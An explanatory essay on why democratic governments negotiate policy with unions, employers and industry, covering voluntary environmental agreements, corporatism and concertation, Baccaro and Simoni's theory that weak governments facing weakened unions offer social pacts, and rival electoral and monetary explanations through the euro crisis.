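# Why governments share policy-making with industry and unions through negotiated agreements

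## What it means for a government to share policy-making

Democratic governments make most policy by passing laws and issuing regulations under them, but they settle some of it by bargaining. European governments have negotiated over wages and pensions with trade unions and employers' associations for decades. They have also negotiated with industry on environmental policy. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) cites a European Commission inventory of more than 300 agreements on pollution, waste and energy use. A negotiated agreement here means a deal on the content of policy that a government reaches by bargaining with private parties, whether or not the deal is legally binding. Political scientists call it a social pact when it covers wages, welfare or labour law and the other parties are the national unions and usually the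 employers. One example is Ireland's Programme for National Recovery of 1987, in which the unions accepted wage restraint and the government promised tax changes that would raise take-home pay.

No law obliges a government to share policy-making with unions and employers. A cabinet with a majority in parliament can write a pension bill itself. Unions and companies have no mandate from the voters, and bargaining with them takes time and usually requires concessions. In *Policy Concertation in Europe*, Baccaro and Simoni (2008) start from the puzzle that only governments have a clear mandate to take binding decisions, yet some of them, in some circumstances, choose to share that power. An explanation therefore has to account for why governments share power in some cases and not in others.

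### From consultation to the transfer of power

Donahue and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Public-Private Collaboration*, use the term collaborative governance for arrangements in which government and private parties share discretion, the freedom to decide what to do and how. Each side helps decide the means and the details of the goal. Governments also work with private parties in many ways that don't involve sharing policy-making. A city that hires a firm to empty the bins to a fixed specification keeps all the discretion, while a donor who funds a museum of her own choosing keeps it herself. Collaborative governance brings more capacity and flexibility, but it also blurs lines of authority.

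The main arrangements form a rough scale from consultation to the outright transfer of power. Börkey and Lévêque order the three in between by how far public authorities intervene.

| Arrangement | Who settles the terms | What the government gives |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The government, after listening | A hearing |
| Self-regulation | The firms | Nothing |
| Public voluntary programme | A public authority; firms join or stay out | Publicity, advice, sometimes money or lighter rules |
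| Negotiated agreement | Both sides together | Usually a promise to hold off legislation |
| Formal transfer of rule-making power | The private parties | Legal force, even against firms that object |

A government that only consults others still makes the decision itself. A US agency that proposes a regulation, for example, normally has to publish the draft and take comments from anyone, but it then decides alone. Informal influence can be large. A minister may consider what the unions will tolerate when drafting a bill, but Baccaro and Simoni would not count that as sharing policy-making, because nobody has set up negotiations.

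In self-regulation, firms adopt rules on their own, without a promise from the government in return. The standard example is the Canadian chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry launched it in the 1980s, after a series of major accidents in Canada and abroad, because it feared that public anger would bring new legislation. It adopted codes of practice and later let outsiders into the inspection teams. It could also expel a company that ignored the codes, although Börkey and Lévêque found that it had never done so.

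In a public voluntary programme, the public authority writes the terms and invites firms to sign up. The European Union's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, which has run since 1993, asks a firm to review its sites, set up an improvement programme and have the results examined by outsiders. The firm may then display a statement of participation, but it cannot negotiate the conditions. Lyon and Maxwell (2009) point out in *Self-regulation, taxation, and public voluntary agreements* that programmes of this type are common in the United States, whereas Europe and Japan have made more use of negotiated agreements. The US Environmental Protection Agency alone had developed more than 60 by 2011, according to Inaraja Vera (2025) in *Voluntary Regulation*. He cautions that "voluntary" describes the decision to join, and that a firm that has joined takes on real obligations. Staying out can also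 be expensive. Denmark offered energy-intensive firms a partial exemption from its carbon tax if they committed to energy-saving investments, and a firm that broke the commitment had to pay back the tax it had avoided.

In a negotiated agreement, by contrast, the two sides write the terms together. In 1995 and 1996, German industry associations pledged to cut energy consumption per unit of output by 20 per cent between 1990 and 2005, and the federal government announced that it would hold off on planned measures on waste heat and energy audits. No contract bound either side. The safety commitments that AI companies have made to governments since 2023 mostly resemble this non-binding kind of agreement. They come closer to self-regulation where the companies decide the substance themselves and the government has promised nothing definite in exchange.

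In the most extreme form of shared policy-making, the state gives private parties the power to make rules for others. The US Congress tried this with coal in 1935. Under the statute, as described in *RC Tway Coal Co. v. Glenn* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 1935), producers of more than two-thirds of a district's tonnage could agree on wages with the representatives of most of its miners. Those wages then became the minimum for every member of the industry code in that district. A mine owner who refused the code faced a prohibitive tax and could not sell coal to the federal government. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936).

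### Private parties and public agencies

Legislatures delegate power constantly, but in the coal case the court objected to who received it. In a passage reproduced in *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), a post on a legal blog, Justice George Sutherland wrote that this was "not even delegation to an official or an official body, presumptively disinterested". The recipients were private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. The companies that mined more than two-thirds of a district's coal, which might be only a few large ones, could agree to a wage that they could afford but their smaller rivals could not.

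Agency officials are unelected, but their agencies answer to the electorate indirectly, through channels that include legislative oversight, control of the budget and review by the courts (Freeman, 2000, *The Private Role in Public Governance*). A public agency also has no competing business of its own to protect, at least in principle. A company answers to its shareholders and a union to its members, and people outside both have no comparable control over either.

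US courts still allow private bodies a large role, provided an official makes the final decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a scheme in which the Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to help run its fund for universal telephone and internet service. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court did so because the commission had kept all the decision-making authority and took only non-binding advice from the company. The commission also appoints the company's board and approves its budget, as the Federalist Society notes in its account of the case. Most negotiated agreements are well within this limit because they bind at most the parties that sign, and the government keeps its power to legislate.

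### Corporatism and concertation

Continental European states have been more willing to let organised groups govern. *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) describes how farmers, employers, unions and the liberal professions obtained semi-public authority to make binding decisions for their own members, in exchange for coordinating their main activities with the government. Corporatism is a lasting system of this sort, in which a few large associations, each representing a whole group, share in making and carrying out policy. *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) treats it as one of several ways to connect organised interests with the state's decision-making structures. The best-known alternative is pluralism, where many groups compete for members and lobby parliament from outside.

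Mussolini, Franco and Salazar all ran regimes that called themselves corporatist and used compulsory associations as instruments of state control. In the democratic version that spread after 1945, the associations accept the primacy of parliament and can refuse to cooperate. The "corporations" are associations of people or firms in similar positions, not companies, as Streeck and Kenworthy explain for American readers. A government that strikes a deal with five individual companies is therefore not practising corporatism, however close the two sides may be.

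An association's size and breadth affect its incentives. A confederation that covers most of the workforce has a reason to restrain its pay claims, because its own members pay the higher prices that result, whereas a small union can ignore its effect on national prices. The confederation's leaders may also be able to make promises on their members' behalf and keep them. Governments have encouraged such bodies by giving them privileged access and sometimes help with recruitment. Accepting is risky for the leaders, because an association that moves too close to the government can lose the confidence of the people it represents.

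Concertation means that a government formally negotiates policy with unions and employers instead of only consulting them, which it can do without a corporatist system in place. Baccaro and Simoni adopt a definition from the political scientist Hugh Compston, which stresses that the decisions concerned, such as the content of legislation, ultimately belong to the state alone. Streeck and Kenworthy distinguish concertation from self-government, in which an association itself runs something such as vocational training or product standards. Concertation keeps conflict between groups with opposed interests in check, while self-government, like agreements with companies, depends on getting competitors to cooperate.

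### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Baccaro and Simoni complain that the literature runs four questions together:

- Why does a government offer to negotiate?
- Once it has offered, when does a deal result?
- When does negotiation outlast the circumstances that produced the deal and become a settled way of making policy?
- Does negotiated policy work better than policy made in another way, such as by law?

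An answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to another. Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, which took office in 1998, sought a social pact but failed to get one, so the reasons for its offer do not explain when deals succeed. Much of the research of the 1970s and 1980s did not address why governments make such offers. It assumed that every advanced society would need concertation sooner or later, and examined only whether unions and employers were organised well enough to supply it. What follows is mainly about why governments make the offer, but the other three questions matter for judging the results.

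Whether an agreement works is harder to establish than it looks. Inaraja Vera uses a formula from Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese, two scholars of regulation:

$$\text{effectiveness} = (\text{number of participants} \times \text{average effect per participant}) + \text{spillover effects}$$

Spillovers are effects on firms that did not join. The average effect is difficult to measure because it requires an estimate of what the participants would have done without the agreement. Suppose eighty firms sign an agreement and each cuts its emissions by 10 per cent, but cheaper technology would have led each to cut them by 9 per cent anyway. The agreement has then achieved a cut of one percentage point per firm, however many firms signed.

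What a voluntary programme is compared with matters just as much. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that public voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, the realistic alternative to a weak programme was no policy, and the programme looks better compared with that than with an ideal law. Critics respond that a voluntary programme, once in place, eases the pressure on politicians to legislate, so it may be part of the reason no law is passed. This can be true even where political opposition had already ruled out a tax.

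### The democratic objection

Sharing policy-making gives a say to people whom voters cannot remove, such as the head of an employers' federation, and people who belong to none of the negotiating organisations may have to live with the result. Even theorists of corporatism, including Schmitter, have doubted its legitimacy. Streeck and Kenworthy record fears that a "cartel of elites" will leave parliament with nothing to decide and that special interests will capture the state. In Germany, environmental groups and opposition parties raised this kind of objection to agreements in which ministries and industry bargained over how ambitious the target itself should be.

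Defenders reply that negotiation can widen consent. A parliamentary majority may include few of the people a reform will burden, and a deal with their organisations brings some of them in. Streeck and Kenworthy argue that members of an association also tend to trust their own representatives more than they trust state officials, so a rule that comes through the association may meet less resistance. Freeman argues more broadly that independent third parties and the regulated firms themselves can supply some accountability alongside the branches of government, and that the "aggregate" accountability is what matters.

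The reply is more convincing for a pension deal, where the unions speak for many of the people who stand to lose, than for a pollution deal, where the companies do not speak for the people who live downwind and cannot consent on their behalf. The Netherlands dealt with this problem by setting environmental targets through a process involving parliament and negotiating with industry only over the means and the timetable. Börkey and Lévêque thought this arrangement was one reason why the Netherlands could use agreements across nearly all of its environmental policy with less controversy than Germany.

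## Weak governments and weakened unions

Baccaro and Simoni address the first of the four questions, why a government offers to negotiate at all. They conclude that governments do so when they are too weak to push a painful reform through alone and face unions that have weakened but can still cause trouble. To reach this conclusion, they first counted how often European governments had made such offers, and then compared four countries in which the government's approach had changed sharply.

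### How often governments offer to negotiate

The count covers Norway and the pre-2004 members of the European Union except Luxembourg, 15 countries in all, from 1974 to 2003. Each government gets two scores a year, one for wages and one for welfare. It scores 1 if it publicly invited unions and employers to negotiate a national wage agreement or to help design social insurance, or if it left them to settle the matter between themselves. It scores 0 if it made policy without formally involving them, even if it had privately made sure the unions would tolerate the result. The evidence comes from monthly reports in the *European Industrial Relations Review*, a specialist periodical.

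The score counts a government's offer whether or not a deal followed. Castater and Han (2016) found that more than a quarter of the social pacts proposed in Western Europe since 1980 never became agreements, so a count of signed pacts would leave out governments that were willing to share power but failed to reach a deal. However, when the periodical reported nothing new, Baccaro and Simoni carried over the previous year's score, which probably makes policy look steadier than it was.

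The share of governments offering to negotiate wages rose and fell in cycles. It was 83 per cent in 1977, based on 12 countries because data for Spain, Finland and Greece are missing. It fell to 47 per cent in 1985 and 40 per cent in 1995, then rose to 73 per cent in 2003. Offers to negotiate welfare became steadily more common until 2000, when only Austria and the United Kingdom made none. By 2003 the share of governments making them had fallen to 60 per cent. In an average year, slightly more than 12 of the 15 governments offered to negotiate wages, welfare or both, with no long-term rise or fall.

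These results count against the view, common around 1990, that concertation was dying out. They also weaken the popular explanation that governments turned to pacts to qualify for the euro. Future euro members became more willing to negotiate over welfare as the deadline approached, but governments across Europe were becoming more willing anyway.

Weakness also cannot fully explain a rate of four in five, because so many governments cannot all have been unusually weak. In some countries, negotiation was the normal way to make policy. The theory that follows therefore addresses the narrower question of why a government starts or stops negotiating, not why so many negotiate in any given year.

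### Four changes of course

To find the sharpest changes, Baccaro and Simoni averaged each country's scores over five-year periods and subtracted each average from the next. A country's average would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 if its government made an offer in one year of the first period and in four years of the second. They then paired countries near the top of the list of changes with countries near the bottom that had similar backgrounds. This follows John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which holds that if two similar cases turn out differently, the cause should be among the few things that set them apart.

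On wages, Britain after 1979 had the largest fall. Ireland, whose economy and industrial relations resembled Britain's, had the second-largest rise, behind Germany, whose attempt at a pact failed. On welfare, Austria had the largest fall. Italy shared the top of the list with Greece and Norway, and Baccaro and Simoni chose it because its governments, like Austria's, were fighting over the cost of public pensions. In the table, union density is the share of employees who belong to a union.

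| Case | Government | Unions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, wages, 1987 | One party with 48.8% of seats | Density down from 57% to 50% in four years | National pact |
| Italy, pensions, 1995 | Technocrats without a clear majority | Losing members, but had just helped to defeat a reform | Negotiated reform |
| Britain, wages, 1979 | New majority after the largest swing since 1945 | At their peak | End of negotiation |
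| Austria, pensions, 2000 | Two-party coalition with 104 of 183 seats | Density down from 60% in 1973 to 36% | Reform passed against union opposition |

Baccaro and Lim (2006), in *Social pacts as coalitions of ‘weak’ and ‘moderate’*, report that Irish unemployment rose from 7.3 per cent in 1980 to 17.3 per cent in 1985, and that public debt reached 134 per cent of GDP. The coalition of Fine Gael and Labour, which had won 86 of the 166 seats, treated the unions as one more lobby. Fianna Fáil, which took over in 1987, was three seats short of a majority and drew votes from workers as well as business, so its leaders found it hard to pass measures that hurt their working-class supporters. In return for promised tax changes, the unions accepted low national pay increases and gave up extra local pay claims for three years.

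The union leaders signed because their members had less to spend after inflation and taxes, despite the large pay rises won in local bargaining between 1980 and 1987. They also feared that an Irish government might copy Margaret Thatcher. Many of their members opposed the pact, and a special conference approved it by only 181 votes to 114. The largest union's 48 delegates decided the result, and that union's ballot had backed the pact by just 400 votes.

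Britain had tried a similar exchange earlier. The Labour Party agreed a "social contract" with the Trades Union Congress in 1973, while still in opposition, and from 1974 the Labour government introduced price and rent controls, subsidies and lower income taxes in return for wage restraint. The union leaders could not deliver that restraint. Pay rises ran at two or three times the agreed level, and unofficial strikes led up to the "winter of discontent" of 1978–79. Thatcher's Conservatives won the next election with a programme that treated union power as one of the country's main problems. They dropped wage negotiations, relied on tight control of the money supply to reduce inflation, and restricted the unions through a series of laws from 1980.

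Italian governments tried and failed to reform pensions in 1990 and 1991. In 1994 a centre-right coalition under Silvio Berlusconi, with 58.1 per cent of the seats in the lower house, drew up a far-reaching reform without the unions. The unions responded with their largest mobilisation since the strikes of the late 1960s, the coalition began to break up, and the government withdrew the plan. The technocrats who replaced it had no popular mandate, and they negotiated with the unions and employers. The employers walked out because they thought the reform too mild, but the government and the unions agreed to tie each pension to the worker's contributions and to phase out "seniority pensions", which had allowed people to retire early after enough years of work. The unions secured a slow transition that largely preserved the pension rights of people close to retirement.

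Austria had long been the model corporatist country, where governments discussed almost every important decision with unions and employers first. After the 1999 election, the Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party tried to renew their coalition with a plan to cut pension spending, which the union confederation opposed. Rathgeb (2017) recounts in *Angewiesen auf schwache Regierungen* ("Relying on weak governments") that the talks failed. The People's Party then formed a government with the populist Freedom Party and passed a very similar reform in July 2000 over the unions' objections. A harsher reform followed in 2003, although a million workers joined strikes and demonstrations against it.

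### What each side gains

Baccaro (2002), in *The Construction of “Democratic” Corporatism in Italy*, credits the political scientist Gerhard Lehmbruch with the idea that weak governments look for partners to share the blame. The explanation of how this works comes mainly from the sociologist Alessandro Pizzorno, who described “political exchange” in 1978. Some reforms impose a definite loss now for an uncertain benefit later, so a government that proposes one needs people to accept the loss. Unions can supply that consent because they hold the loyalty of many of the people who will bear the loss. In return, the government gives unions a say in policy and the status and resources that come with it.

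Baccaro and Simoni keep this mechanism but restrict it to certain governments. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. A government wants to pass a reform that will hurt workers.
2. It can't be sure of enough support in parliament, or it fears that its own side will split once the protests begin.
3. The unions could still disrupt the reform, so ignoring them is dangerous.
4. The unions have recently lost ground, so they will settle for less than they once would have.

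The government then opens negotiations, because a union that helped write a reform will find it hard to lead a revolt against it. Unlike an AI company, a union confederation represents the people who lose from the reform, and the strategy depends on having such a partner.

Unions have come to gain less from these agreements. Baccaro and Heeb (2011) report in *Social dialogue during the financial and economic crisis* that unions that held back on wages in the 1960s and 1970s received better social programmes and shorter working hours. In the pacts of the 1990s, they often got little more than a softer version of a reform that was coming anyway. But Compston (2003) points out that each participant has a veto when policy is made by agreement, so a union that takes part can still at least block measures it finds unacceptable.

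Pizzorno thought such arrangements would always break down. Union leaders who help to govern must sometimes act against what their members want, and he expected the members to rebel. Something like this happened in Italy in July 1992, when union leaders gave up the automatic link between wages and prices without a ratification vote, just as the factories were closing for the summer. Angry workers confronted them in many cities. The unions held binding votes on the next wage agreement, in 1993, and on the 1995 pension reform, which 64 per cent of four and a half million voters accepted. Baccaro argues that these votes preserved the agreements, because opponents could no longer claim to speak for most workers and chose not to fight on. In Ireland the agreements had lasted twenty years when Baccaro and Simoni wrote, and the two researchers saw no sign of an end. Ten years later Baccaro and Galindo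 (2018), in *Are social pacts still viable in today's world of work?*, described social pacts in general as being in profound crisis.

### Why middling unions get the most offers

If governments negotiated out of fear alone, the strongest unions would receive the most offers. Baccaro and Simoni find a curve instead, with willingness highest when unions are neither very strong nor very weak. They explain the curve in words, but a simple inequality brings out the reasoning. A government gains from negotiating when

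$$p \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the unions would defeat a reform imposed on them, *L* is what the government would lose if they did, and *c* is what it would give up by making the concessions the unions want in return for their consent. Both *p* and *c* rise with union strength.

Suppose the government would lose 100 from a defeat. A weak union might have a 5 per cent chance of inflicting one and ask for concessions worth 10, so the government does better to act alone and accept an expected loss of 5. A moderately strong union might have a 50 per cent chance and ask for 30, so a deal reduces the government's expected loss from 50 to 30. A very strong union might have a 90 per cent chance but ask for 95, which is more than the expected loss of 90, so the government may as well fight.

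These numbers are invented, and they produce a curve only because the union's demands rise slowly at first and steeply later. The British and Irish cases give some reason to expect that pattern. British unions in the 1970s could hold up any negotiation until they got everything they asked for, and local strikes could then undo the deals their leaders signed, which made those deals worth less to the government. Irish leaders who had watched their membership shrink were readier to compromise. Government weakness enters the same inequality through *p*, which is higher for a fragile coalition because a given amount of protest is more likely to break it.

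The curve does not fit all of British history, however. Labour made its social contract with unions that were already very strong, and it tried to revive the arrangement before the 1979 election. The curve predicts that Labour would have avoided such a deal. It probably pursued one because of its ties to the unions and because, in 1974, the contract had not yet failed.

### Employers, money and party

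Baccaro and Simoni reject two other explanations that looked plausible beforehand. One is that governments do what organised employers want. Ireland's main employers' association said in December 1986 and again in June 1987 that it wanted pay talks to stay local. British industrialists campaigned against Thatcher's monetary policy because it had raised interest rates so steeply. Italian employers pressed Berlusconi to be tougher in 1994 and left the talks in 1995. There was too little evidence to judge the Austrian case.

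Baccaro and Lim found that employers played little part in starting pacts but were very important in sustaining them. Irish employers signed reluctantly in 1987 and became strong supporters once they saw that central agreements held wages down. Italian employers never got comparable results, and went back to lobbying for deregulation when the centre-right won a large majority in 2001.

The other rejected explanation concerns monetary policy. A government committed to full employment has to persuade unions to limit their pay claims, or wages and prices will keep pushing each other up. Where an independent central bank is determined to keep inflation low, excessive pay claims lead to unemployment, so unions should restrain themselves and the government needs a deal less. The cases mostly contradict this. Ireland combined a hard currency with a central wage pact, and Italy negotiated throughout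 the 1990s while its central bank was imitating Germany's. Austria's central bank had been strict since the early 1980s, yet concertation continued undisturbed there until 2000. The British case is inconclusive because the country's monetary policy and its attitude to the unions changed at the same time.

Which party governed mattered, but only in combination with past experience. Both governments that abandoned negotiation were conservative, but the British Conservatives and the Austrian People's Party had each supported it before concluding that it had made their country's problems worse. In Italy, governments that included Socialists did not try to negotiate pensions at the start of the 1990s, and the centre-left took up negotiation after Berlusconi had shown what could happen without it. Ireland fits less well, because the parties in power before and after the change represented much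 the same interests.

Party competition may explain more of the Austrian break than this account suggests. Rathgeb and Klitgaard (2021), in *Protagonists or consenters*, argue that radical right parties attack union power where unions are closely tied to the social democrats, the radical right's main rivals for working-class votes. On that reading, the Freedom Party had a lasting motive to weaken the unions, whatever it thought of past negotiations. The coalition's strong position in parliament made it possible to exclude them.

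### How well the argument holds up

Baccaro and Simoni call their conclusions working hypotheses, and the caution is justified. They drew the theory from the same four cases they use to illustrate it, and they picked those cases because the changes were extreme. With four cases, they also can't tell which cause mattered most, because both governments that ended negotiation were strong, conservative and disillusioned with it.

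Italy offers a tighter comparison than any of the chosen pairs, because the pension system and the unions hardly changed between 1994 and 1995. In 1994 a government with a solid majority in the lower house acted alone, and in 1995 a government without one negotiated. That supports the theory, although the second government had also just seen the first one fail. The Italian government of 1992 fits the theory less well. It had a majority of 16 in the lower house and of a single seat in the upper, and corruption investigations were destroying the parties behind it. Yet it passed a drastic pension reform without formal negotiations, which it managed by leaving alone the seniority pensions that the unions cared about most. A weak government can therefore win consent through informal concessions and still score 0.

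In Ireland, too, the seat count is an incomplete measure of the government's strength. In September 1987 Alan Dukes, the leader of Fine Gael, announced that his party would not oppose the main elements of the government's economic policy as long as the policy was heading in the right direction. So even before the pact was concluded later that year, the governing party, Fianna Fáil, had a good chance of passing its budget cuts. It may still have wanted an agreement with the unions, because Fine Gael's votes could not prevent a strike.

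Austria is the hardest case for the theory that weak governments negotiate. The Social Democrats and the People's Party held 123 of the 183 seats after the 1995 election and still negotiated, while the new coalition that stopped negotiating held only 104. Baccaro and Simoni reply that a government's strength depended on the issue. More than a quarter of the Social Democratic members of parliament in the late 1990s were union officials, who could block a pension reform from inside the government, and the new coalition had very few. This explains the Austrian case convincingly, but it stretches the theory. If a government with two-thirds of the seats can count as weak, it is hard to name one that cannot, and a critic could say that Baccaro and Simoni infer weakness from the decision to negotiate.

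Rathgeb partly answers that criticism, because he looks for division within the government separately from its decision to bring in the unions. The coalition that imposed the pension reform in 2000 soon quarrelled over severance pay, the lump sum that Austrian employers owed to workers they dismissed after at least three years. The People's Party wanted workers to start earning entitlements after one year in a job, while the Freedom Party, worried about its blue-collar voters, wanted them to start on the first day. When the talks stalled, the coalition handed the question to the unions and employers, who agreed on entitlements from the first day, funded by a contribution of 1.53 per cent of wages. The coalition thus relied on the unions it had excluded when its parties were united. Rathgeb's evidence comes from press reports and interviews with officials and politicians, although he could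 not reach the Freedom Party minister whose veto was central to a second dispute, over unemployment benefits. In *Strong Governments, Precarious Workers*, a later book comparing Austria, Denmark and Sweden, Rathgeb concludes more generally that governments can shut unions out when they have a united majority.

Union strength is also hard to define. "Weakened" describes a recent decline and "middling" describes a level, so weakened unions are not necessarily middling ones. Austrian unions had lost far more members than Irish ones, so judged by decline alone, they should have been attractive partners. Baccaro and Simoni say they may have been too weak to frighten the government, because the public largely ignored their protests. But a million people took part in 2003, which shows that the unions could still mobilise on a large scale. Telling whether the Austrian unions were too weak or the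 government was simply determined would require a measure of strength fixed in advance.

Korea is an example from outside Europe. During the Asian financial crisis in 1997, it elected a president whose coalition held only 121 seats, short of the 150 that Baccaro and Lim give as a majority. He soon obtained a pact with unions and employers that made it easier to lay workers off and gave unions new rights. Three days later, delegates of the more militant union confederation rejected it by 184 votes to 88, and the arrangement never recovered. The president's weak position explains why he offered the pact, but its survival depended on a struggle within the unions that he did not control.

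Studies of larger groups of countries support parts of the theory. In *When are concerted reforms feasible?*, Avdagic compared 14 European countries to find which combinations of conditions went with social pacts. Severe economic problems led to pacts only where governments were electorally weak, union centralisation was intermediate, or both. (Centralisation is the degree to which national leaders, rather than individual unions or workplaces, make decisions.) She found three routes to a pact, so weak government seems to be one common condition among several.

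Castater and Han found that offers were more likely where unions were moderately centralised. This resembles the curve, but centralisation is different from the ability to call strikes. They also found that agreements were more likely where unions were highly centralised. The unions that attract the most offers may therefore be less able to accept them, which could be one reason why so many proposals fail.

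During the financial crisis of 2008–2010, the effect of union strength depended on how hard a country had been hit. Of the 44 countries that Baccaro and Heeb examined, 13 reached a national agreement or a major agreement for one sector. Agreements were often absent in countries with a severe crisis and weak unions, and in countries with a mild crisis and strong unions. They suggest that governments in the second group feared conceding too much for a deal they could do without. In the inequality, a mild crisis lowers *L*, the loss from a failed reform, so the concessions a strong union demands are no longer worth making. Baccaro and Heeb did not test whether government weakness mattered.

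## Rival explanations of social pacts and of their decline

In Baccaro and Simoni's theory, union protest is the main danger to a government with an unpopular reform to pass. Other political scientists think governments worry more about the next election, the effects of tight money or, during the euro crisis, the bond market. Any explanation must also account for why, after 2008, several governments that had signed pacts in the 1990s imposed harsher reforms alone.

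### Pacts as protection at the ballot box

Hamann and Kelly (2007), in *Party politics and the re-emergence of social pacts in Western Europe*, argue that parties offer unions a pact when they expect it to reduce the votes they lose by cutting pensions. Once unions have signed a pension reform, an opposition party will struggle to portray it as an attack on workers. A party that expects to win more votes by confronting the unions has no such reason to negotiate, so it legislates. Hamann and Kelly illustrate the argument with the Netherlands, Ireland and Austria. They challenge the usual view that pacts were a response to economic trouble.

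By one count, governments in 16 West European countries proposed 157 pacts between 1980 and 2006. Unions, and sometimes employers, rejected 47 of them, or three in ten. The other 110 became agreements on wages, welfare or labour markets.

Hamann and Kelly's *Parties, Elections and Policy Reforms in Western Europe* (2010) tested the idea statistically, treating each government's choice as either offering a pact or legislating alone. According to Molina's (2013) review, governments that had lost votes at the previous election were more likely to offer a pact, as were coalitions, weak executives and governments of the centre or left. Economic conditions, the type of welfare state and the degree of coordination in wage bargaining made no difference.

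A party that has lost votes has usually lost seats too, so the main result fits the weakness theory almost as well as the electoral one. *Sharing the rewards, dividing the costs?* (Hamann, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) looked more directly at election results between 1980 and 2012. Governments that made pacts won a larger share of the vote at the next election and were more likely to stay in office. Among governments that reformed by legislation alone, single-party majorities lost the most support, minority governments lost less, and majority coalitions lost the least.

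This fits poorly with the earlier finding, because single-party majorities had the most to lose from acting alone, yet coalitions were keener to negotiate. Voters may find it easier to blame a single governing party, and coalitions may negotiate for another reason, such as settling a dispute between the partners. It is also hard to be sure that the pacts won the votes, because a government with a mild reform may find it easier both to get the unions to sign and to win the next election.

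Molina criticises the 2010 tests for leaving out the threat of a political strike, which need not depend on how well unions coordinate their bargaining. He adds that governments want their reforms to be effective as well as popular, and wage restraint achieves little if unions ignore it when they negotiate pay. Some of the offers may also have been insincere. Such offers still fit the electoral argument, because ministers can tell voters that they tried, but they are poor evidence that a government was willing to share power.

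### Tight money as a threat to unions

In Baccaro and Simoni's account, governments make concessions because they fear what unions can do to them. Hassel (2003), in *The Politics of Social Pacts*, argues that it is mainly governments that threaten unions. In the 1970s a government that wanted wage restraint had to offer unions something in return. Unions' bargaining position weakened as other countries copied the West German central bank, which had raised interest rates sharply after the 1973 oil shock, or tied their currencies to the mark. Large pay rises now led to job losses, so unions could either negotiate restraint or let unemployment force it on them. Governments still made concessions, such as tax reforms or a delay in welfare cuts, but Hassel considers them "not vital".

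Hassel makes the argument in words, but it amounts to a comparison. A union accepts restraint when

$$r - s < q \times U$$

Here *r* is what its members give up in pay, *s* is what the government offers in return, *U* is what they would lose if high pay claims led to unemployment, and *q* is the chance that the authorities would let that happen. Suppose the members would give up 20 under restraint and lose 60 from unemployment. If the union puts *q* at 10 per cent, it expects to lose 6 by refusing, so the government has to offer more than 14. At 50 per cent the expected loss is 30, which is more than the 20 they would give up, so the union should accept restraint without any compensation. The government can therefore offer less if it convinces the union that it would let high pay claims lead to unemployment.

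Many unions had reason to doubt that governments would stop protecting firms and workers from the effects of rising costs. Between 1979 and 1990 the mark rose by 63.5 per cent against the Italian lira and 45.2 per cent against the French franc, although both countries had joined a system meant to keep exchange rates stable. Devaluation had repeatedly helped firms whose costs had risen too fast, and early retirement schemes supported many workers who still lost their jobs. In Hassel's account, governments used the talks partly to persuade unions that this protection was ending.

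Waiting for unemployment to bring wages down can take a long time. Britain switched to tight monetary policy in 1979, but its pay rises and inflation did not fall to the German level until 1992, and unemployment more than doubled during the 1980s. A central bank can tolerate that more easily than a government can. Hassel therefore expects governments to negotiate where unions are well enough organised to matter but do not yet adjust their claims to monetary policy. Ireland and Italy fit this description. British bargaining was too local for a national deal to have much effect, while West German unions had already learned to expect the central bank to react.

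Baccaro and Simoni rejected a monetary explanation different from Hassel's, namely that a strict central bank makes pacts unnecessary. Hassel argues that when money is tight, the government gives up less to get a pact, and that pacts are especially useful during the change to a hard currency. The Irish and Italian pacts therefore do not count against this argument.

The cases are not strong evidence for Hassel's argument either, because Hassel offers them as illustrations, not as a test. Ireland is also a poor example of unions accepting restraint without compensation. Baccaro (2015), in *Labor Market Adjustment in Europe*, notes that tax cuts gave unions in Ireland, as in Finland, a clear material reason to sign. Irish union delegates approved the 1987 pact so narrowly that the promised tax changes may well have been vital to its approval.

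The threat is also more effective in wage bargaining than in welfare reform. Excessive pay claims can soon lead to job losses among union members, but the harm from blocking a pension reform appears much later. Hassel concedes this, and adds that a hard line on monetary policy and public spending can secure wage restraint while destroying cooperation on welfare, as it did with the German pension reform of 1996.

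Hassel's account partly overlaps with the weakness theory, because her governments negotiate to avoid unemployment that would be too damaging politically. The two accounts differ over what determines the size of the concessions. If governments negotiate because unions can defeat them, concessions should depend on how much trouble the unions can cause. On Hassel's account, concessions should shrink as the commitment to tight money becomes more believable, even if the unions are as able to strike as before.

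### Why several governments acted alone after 2008

Many of the reforms that followed the euro crisis were unilateral, although the crisis had looked like an occasion for new pacts. From 2010 investors demanded very high interest rates to lend to Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, all of which had negotiated reforms with unions in the 1990s. In late 2009 the Irish unions had already proposed that public employees take 12 days of unpaid leave instead of a pay cut. According to Baccaro, the government came close to accepting, then imposed a cut. Spain's Socialist government reduced public sector pay by an average of 5 per cent in 2010, and made dismissals easier after talks between unions and employers failed.

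Baccaro argues that the two sides had too little left to trade. Governments had no money for compensation, and the cuts were larger than union leaders could defend to their members. Ministers under pressure from lenders also thought negotiation too slow. Many people had come to see the unions as defenders of older workers in secure jobs. Italian and Spanish unions had added to that reputation by using the earlier pacts to protect older workers' pensions at younger workers' expense.

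None of this ruled out a deal in Spain. In February 2011 the unions accepted a pension reform that they had protested against a year before, and obtained €400 a month for unemployed people whose benefits had run out. The government had been setting tight deadlines for such negotiations and issuing decrees when the talks failed, so the unions knew that refusing would probably not save the old pension rules.

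Pepper Culpepper and Aidan Regan put more weight on the unions' own decline. In *Why Don't Governments Need Trade Unions Anymore?* (2014), they argue that unions in Ireland and Italy had lost members and public trust, so they could no longer do much to deter governments from unilateral reform, and their support did little to convince the public that a reform was fair. This resembles the weak-union end of Baccaro and Simoni's curve, with the loss of public trust added.

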